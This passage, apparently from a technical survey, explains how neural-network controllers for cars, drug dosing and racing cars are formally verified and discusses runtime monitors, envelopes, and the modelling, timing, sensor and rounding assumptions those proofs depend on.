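Two studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the split to new plants. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) considers a car that follows another on a single lane. This problem is harder than the earlier cruise control problem because the front car may brake or accelerate at any moment and the rear car's brakes may deliver less than their full power. The invariant requires that the cars would stop at least a car length apart if the front car braked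 as hard as possible and the rear car braked only as hard as its brakes guarantee. KeYmaera X checks the finished safety proof in well under a minute.

Both tested networks failed the check. For the first, the tool listed 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. Front cars rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had little chance to learn about hard braking.

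Prebet and colleagues trained the second network with frequent emergency stops, and it then drove behind a braking car in 1,000 test runs without a crash. The tool still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

The drug-delivery study *Vancomycert* uses the same split for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose will add does not exceed the limit. *Vancomycert* proves in the proof assistant Rocq that this condition keeps the total from ever rising above the limit, because every earlier dose has passed its peak and is declining by the time of the next dose. The peak involves exponentials, but for a given patient it is a constant times the dose, so the condition on the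 network is linear and the verifier Marabou can check it without anything like Mosaic.

This proof has some limitations. Rocq takes Marabou's output as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. The theorem's running total counts only the controller's doses, so as stated it fully covers only patients who start with none of the drug in their blood. The researchers also didn't evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would pass the same check.

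### Dividing the task into stretches

A long run can also be split in time, if each stretch ends in a state from which the next stretch may start. In the toy loop, suppose the target is constant except for occasional jumps of up to 2, the controller uses feedforward, and the actuator is strong enough for the whole command. If the error is at most 2.3 after a jump, then nine steps later it is at most 0.3 under any pushes of up to 0.1, and it stays within that bound until the next jump. That jump adds at most 2, so the error is again at most 2.3. One nine-step proof therefore covers any number of jumps, as long as they come at least nine steps apart.

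Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a simulated model racing car. They build tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree turns to either side and 120-degree turns to either side. Each kind has a precondition, which is a box of states in which the car may enter, and a postcondition, which is a box in which it must leave. The proof has two parts:

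- From every state in a segment's entry box, the car reaches the exit box without touching a wall.
- Every exit box lies inside the entry box of every segment that could come next.

By induction, the car then completes any track made of any number of these segments in any order. The guarantee includes progress as well as safety, because the car has to reach each exit.

The controller works from 21 laser distance readings with a range of 5 metres and doesn't receive the car's position. A separate network predicts the type of segment and selects a steering network. The prediction can be wrong, because a sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner comes into range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the whole combination, including wrong predictions, with a reachability tool called Verisig.

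To find the boxes, they simulated runs from random states and enlarged a box whenever a run ended outside it. The resulting entry box is only 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres across, allows headings within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and fixes the speed at 2.4 metres per second. The proofs used slightly larger boxes to allow for the tool's over-approximation.

Even so, the proof took a lot of computation. They divided each turn's entry box into 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from 6 to 12 hours, depending on the turn. The four turns therefore took about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each core handled one piece at a time. Bounding the networks took only about 5% of this time. Much of the difficulty comes from the laser readings, because a beam may hit either of two walls when the car's position is uncertain, and the tool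 has to follow both cases.

Sampled control made verification harder because the controller runs only ten times a second, so the car can be 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller takes its first reading there. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, they had to split the proof for each turn into 20 pieces, each of which took two to three hours to verify.

Straights can have any length, so no fixed horizon covers them all. For a straight, the proof shows that the car enters a set of states and keeps returning to it after a fixed number of steps, each time farther along the track. The car may leave the set in between if it stays within wider limits. It does leave, for example, when it starts at the edge pointing slightly outward. Such a set is easier to find than one the car never leaves.

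Splitting the task also made training easier. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never completed a full lap safely, while the networks for individual turns, with 64 per layer, learned quickly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses segments of a similar racing track, with an even simpler handover between them. Given perfect state estimates, its controller ends every segment with a heading of zero, which is the condition for entering the next one.

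### Enforcing the envelope while the system runs

If a network fails the check, engineers can still use it behind a runtime monitor. At every step, the monitor checks the network's command against the envelope and replaces it if it falls outside. In the toy loop at x = 2.5, the envelope allows commands of −0.1 or less. If a faulty network outputs 0.3, the monitor could substitute −0.1, which keeps the state at 3 or below, or the full −0.7, which brings it to 2.4 or below. With either replacement, the state stays in [−3, 3] whatever the network outputs.

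Prebet and colleagues tried two monitors on their first highway network. One brakes when the network chooses a forbidden action, and the other takes the permitted action that the network ranks highest. In 1,000 runs where the car ahead made an emergency stop and the rear car had weak brakes, the network alone crashed 99.6% of the time. With either monitor it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

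Checking the envelope at each step takes little computation, because ModelPlex has already reduced it to a formula that needs only current measurements. It is harder to provide a fallback that is safe from every state in the invariant, and to measure every quantity in the formula reliably for as long as the system runs. Braking works as the fallback for a car in a single lane, but Prebet and colleagues point out that some applications have no obvious fallback.

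Performance can suffer as well. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, calls extensive interference from monitors undesirable and notes that shielding a network during training confines it to options that engineers have already verified. Mitsch instead proposes using the envelope to reward the network for its safety margin during training, so that the monitor rarely has to act. Verification can also reduce interference. In the retrained cruise control, the backup brake is needed only in the one small region that the proof doesn't cover.

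### Who finds the envelope?

The main objection to both splits is that they start from something a verifier doesn't supply. Ivanov and colleagues argue that, for envelopes, converting a requirement on the loop into a condition on the network is essentially the same problem as finding an invariant, so the method works only where someone has already done that conversion. Their own segments and entry boxes also took effort, including three or four attempts with different training rewards.

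Teuber and colleagues reply that control theory has already produced many envelopes, and their case studies support this. Besides the aircraft envelope, they adapted one written for another purpose to a Zeppelin that avoids obstacles in gusty wind. Their network flew 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the check found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The training wind was random and almost never produced the dangerous sequences of gusts.

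The reply is strongest for cars and aircraft, where decades of work have identified the worst case and the manoeuvre that handles it. For something new, like the seed-shaped glider, an engineer would probably have to find both from scratch. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) automates part of the work. Given an invariant, its method automatically constructs a "bridge", a condition that the network's step guarantees and that is enough for the plant's step to preserve the invariant. In the toy loop, |1.2x + u| ≤ 2.9 is such a bridge. Checking the two steps separately scaled much better than checking them together, but someone must still supply the invariant.

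*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets over a finite horizon to prove that suitable commands can always keep the plant within a certain set of states, whatever the disturbance. It then uses a general derivation in differential dynamic logic to prove that the corresponding envelope is safe for all time.

An envelope can also be too cautious. Suppose an engineer allows for pushes of 0.2 in the toy loop when the real ones never exceed 0.1. The condition on [−3, 3] becomes |1.2x + u| ≤ 2.8, and π fails it at x = 3 although it is safe there. No controller limited to 0.7 could pass, so the engineer would have to shrink the region to [−2.5, 2.5] and exclude states that π can handle. Mitsch describes a related difficulty in training. When a learned estimate of safety disagrees with an envelope, it can be hard to tell whether the estimate is too optimistic or the envelope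 too strict.

A failed check therefore doesn't prove that the network is at fault; only an actual failing run does. In the aircraft and highway studies, every network that failed the check also failed in an actual run. Teuber and colleagues describe the current bottleneck as a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time. Over-caution may become the main problem once networks improve.

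## What does a proof about the model say about the real machine?

Every proof so far is about a set of equations, and it holds for a real machine only if the machine behaves as they assume. For the toy loop with a target of zero, the strongest result covers any start in [−2.9, 2.9] and any pushes of up to 0.1: the state stays in [−3, 3] and ends up within 0.21 of zero. It rests on five assumptions, and closed-loop guarantees generally rest on the same five. (Where a guarantee doesn't mention disturbances, the assumed bound is zero.)

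| Assumption | In the toy proof | A departure that breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equations | Without a command, the state grows by a factor of exactly 1.2 per step | A factor of 1.21 |
| Disturbance bound | No push exceeds 0.1 | A constant push of 0.2, for starts above 2.5 |
| State readings | The network receives the exact state | A sensor stuck at zero, which makes the command zero too |
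| Timing | The network runs once a second and its command takes effect at once | Readings 3.3 seconds apart, which leave the state swinging between about −1 and 1 |
| Arithmetic | The computer evaluates π exactly | Rounding errors as large as the command itself |

### A slightly wrong coefficient

Suppose the real plant multiplies the state by a instead of 1.2. Far from zero, the command is at its limit of 0.7, so with no disturbance a positive state x shrinks only if (a − 1)x < 0.7, or x < 0.7/(a − 1). This threshold is 3.5 for a = 1.2 and 2.8 for a = 1.25, so a 4% error in the coefficient shrinks the region of starts that converge to zero by 20%. With a = 1.25, a run from 3, which the original proof covers, goes to 3.05 and keeps growing. If a is 1.7 or more, no nonzero start converges to zero.

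With pushes of up to 0.1, the point of no return is 0.6/(a − 1). For a = 1.2 this is exactly 3, the edge of [−3, 3], so the proof has no margin. If the real coefficient is 1.21, a difference of less than 1%, the point of no return drops to about 2.86. Under a constant push of 0.1, a run that starts at 2.9 then leaves [−3, 3] at step 7 and [−5, 5] at step 21.

A worn actuator has a similar effect. If it delivers only 85% of each command, then with no disturbance the point of no return falls from 3.5 to 2.975. A verifier can't detect any of this, because it checks only the equations it is given.

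### The timing model can change the verdict

In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, tools reached different verdicts on the single-pendulum benchmark because they modeled the controller's timing differently. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that runs every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. With continuous updates, immrax found a violation. When the pendulum starts at the largest allowed angle and speed, it is still above 1 radian after half a second. Both verdicts are correct for the systems the tools analyzed.

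Approximating the plant's motion can also change a verification result, as it did for both versions of the goal task with a cart on a spring. The cart must reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 within 5 seconds. All four competition tools proved this in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues marked both specifications as false for their Euler approximation with half-second steps, because sampled runs missed the goal at every step. They say only that such runs suggest a failure, but a short calculation confirms it.

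Apart from a small force from the swinging weight, the position x₁ and velocity x₂ obey ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, so the point (x₁, x₂) moves around a circle. An Euler step follows the tangent and lands outside the circle. Each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √1.25, or about 1.118, and the weight can change the new distance by at most 0.05. Every starting point is at least 0.86 from the centre, so from step 2 onwards the distance is at least 0.97. No point in the goal is more than 0.93 from the centre, and at steps 0 and 1 the cart is still too far to one side to be in the goal. So no controller could reach the goal in the Euler version.

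Real controllers don't match any of these models exactly. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that most systems run at a fixed rate with slight fluctuations. They also measured how the assumed rate affects what an analysis can prove, using a system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. They divided the airplane's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. With one reading per second, they could prove that the airplane stays on the runway from 90% of the cells. The share was 76% with ten readings per second and zero with a hundred. As with the cart and pole, the analysis loses precision over the extra steps, so the lower shares don't necessarily mean that the airplane is less safe at higher rates.

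For continuous updates, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin for error, which let them cover 84% of the cells. They estimated the margins from samples and then tried to confirm them with open-loop verifiers. The results were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells, so the 84% coverage was not fully proved. Tools have since improved on such queries, as the 2026 LinearizeNN benchmark results showed.

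### A verified controller in a real car

Few studies have tested a verified controller on real hardware. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) did so in *Case Study*, using a model racing car that drives down a hallway and around a right-angle turn. As in the later work on track segments described above, the network steers using only 21 rays from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor.

The proof uses a model of the car's motion with four state variables. The model ignores sideways slip, which is small at low speed, and calculates each lidar ray's length from the car's position and the surrounding walls. The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip. Verisig, the verification tool, could handle about 40 rays, whereas a full scan has 1,081.

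Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers for the 21-ray setup, and Verisig proved ten of them safe. It had to split the starting strip into pieces, and some controllers needed smaller pieces than others. The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the one in the proof. The table groups the results by how the verification went.

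| Verification result | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 90% of runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults that covering the surfaces didn't eliminate, and they describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. But the two unverified controllers did just as well, so the results show only that controllers proved safe in the model were mostly safe in a hallway that resembled it.

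In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers were safe in only 64% of runs, and one of them crashed every time. A ray that hits a reflective surface may not return, and the car then receives a reading as if the way were clear. The model did not include such readings. Controllers that were easier to verify did better, perhaps because they are less sensitive to their inputs, though the training method may explain this instead. Six of the seven controllers in the top row came from the same learning algorithm, and the seventh was safe in only two of its ten runs.

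The researchers reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. The controller that had crashed in every real run was safe in 24% of these simulations, while one that had been safe in nine of ten real runs was safe in 83%. The fault can therefore be added to the model, but the learning algorithms they used couldn't produce a controller robust to it, so they had no better controller to verify.

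### Cameras and noisy estimates

Cameras make the problem harder because nobody has an equation that gives the image for each position of an airplane. In the taxiing study, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used a generative neural network from earlier work as a stand-in for the camera. It takes the airplane's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variations in the surroundings. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, which the controller uses to estimate the position and heading. Joining this network to the controller's network gives a single network with four inputs, which an ordinary verifier can analyse.

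A proof about the joined network covers every image that the generator can produce, but it doesn't cover others, such as an image with a shadow or a wet patch that never appeared in the generator's training data. The proof also applies only to a controller that receives the reduced version of the camera images, which were originally 200 by 360 pixels in colour.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller receives the true state plus an error within known bounds, instead of modeling images. For each state on a grid, their method works backwards in time to compute how close the system can come to failure within the time horizon if the error takes its worst value at every moment. Every state where this worst-case distance is positive is safe, up to the accuracy of the grid.

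They applied this to a similar taxiing airplane, which fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. To find realistic error bounds, they ran its vision network on test images from a flight simulator. With bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, they could prove that the airplane stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its usual start. When they widened the bounds to cover 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, although controllers with different settings passed.

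The guarantee therefore assumes that errors with a real camera are no larger than the chosen bounds. About 0.3% of the simulator errors already exceed them, so a run with several hundred images could easily include such an error. The proof doesn't cover that run, though a single large error won't necessarily cause an accident.

Error bounds can also change over time. In the same study, a lunar rover estimates its position from camera images, and the estimate gets worse in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the error bound grow by 0.1 metres per second until the rover turns on its headlights, which resets the bound to zero. They used alpha-beta-CROWN to limit the range of commands the network could give over all estimates that the error bound allows. From these command limits they worked out how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and a rule turns on the lights before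 that time runs out. This avoids using one fixed error bound for the whole run, but the assumed growth rate still has to be right.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits. If a computer works out 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format, it gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. With 64 bits, or in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gets 1.

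Rounding could make even the toy controller fail. Suppose the network adds 100,000,000 to its command in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In exact arithmetic the command is unchanged, so every proof still holds. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so any command between −0.7 and 0.7 is lost to rounding and becomes zero. The state then diverges from every nonzero start.

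Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output of the deployed network. They proved that the first property doesn't imply the second. None of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. To be practically sound, a verifier would need details of the deployed system's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. It can also change from run to run on parallel hardware.

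One alternative is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with neural-network code, including 296 from reinforcement learning. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Even a single activation function can lose basic properties in floating-point arithmetic. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls slightly when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

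A more promising approach proves the property for the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for image classifiers. The method bounds how far the rounded outputs can be from the exact ones for every input near a given image, and it takes milliseconds per image. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the separate program that applies it is unverified. The theory covers ReLU but not smooth activations such as tanh, which many controllers use.

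Murray also looked for false certificates from an earlier verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray found none on test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Other inputs did have false certificates, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, much like those in the toy example. With these constants, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates for one network were false at the usual distance.

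These results are for classifiers, so they don't transfer directly to controllers. Still, they suggest that rounding is a minor problem for a normally trained network, at least compared with a missing laser ray. For a controller, we could bound the rounding error and include it in the proof as a small extra disturbance on the command.

### Are the proofs empty?

Proofs and tests both depend on assumptions that may not hold for the real machine. The car controller that crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway was safe in nine of ten when the surfaces were covered, so tests in the covered hallway would not have revealed the problem. The proof at least has an explicit assumption, that each ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, which an engineer can check for a given building.

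An engineer can also weaken some assumptions by allowing for a larger disturbance. Suppose the engineer knows only that the toy plant's factor is between 1.15 and 1.25. The difference from 1.2 then changes the next state by at most 0.05|x|, which is at most 0.12 for |x| ≤ 2.4. Adding the real pushes of up to 0.1 gives a total disturbance of up to 0.22. The largest possible next state is 1.2 × 2.4 − 0.7 + 0.22 = 2.4, so the state never leaves [−2.4, 2.4] for any factor in the range. The region is a fifth smaller than before, but the proof no longer depends on the exact factor. Ivanov and colleagues note that methods for validating models could supply worst-case error bounds for the car's equations of motion. Lin and colleagues note that bounds on perception errors can always be made wide enough to cover the errors that occur in use, but the analysis becomes more conservative.

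This only works up to a point. In the toy loop, no interval is invariant once the total disturbance can exceed 0.5, and a sensor stuck at zero can change the command by 0.7. Similarly, a missing laser ray can make a nearby wall look like a clear path of 5 metres. Faults like these need to be modelled separately or handled with a second sensor.

An engineer can also check some assumptions while the machine runs. In the toy loop, a monitor can compare each new state with the model's prediction, 1.2x + u. As long as the difference is at most 0.1, the original proof covers that step, whatever caused the difference. If the true factor is 1.25 and the state is 2.5, the model predicts 2.3 but the next state is 2.425. The difference of 0.125 triggers an alarm while the controller can still bring the state back to zero. But the monitor depends on the same readings as the controller. If the sensor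 is stuck at zero, the command, the prediction and the next reading are all zero, so the monitor raises no alarm while the real state grows.
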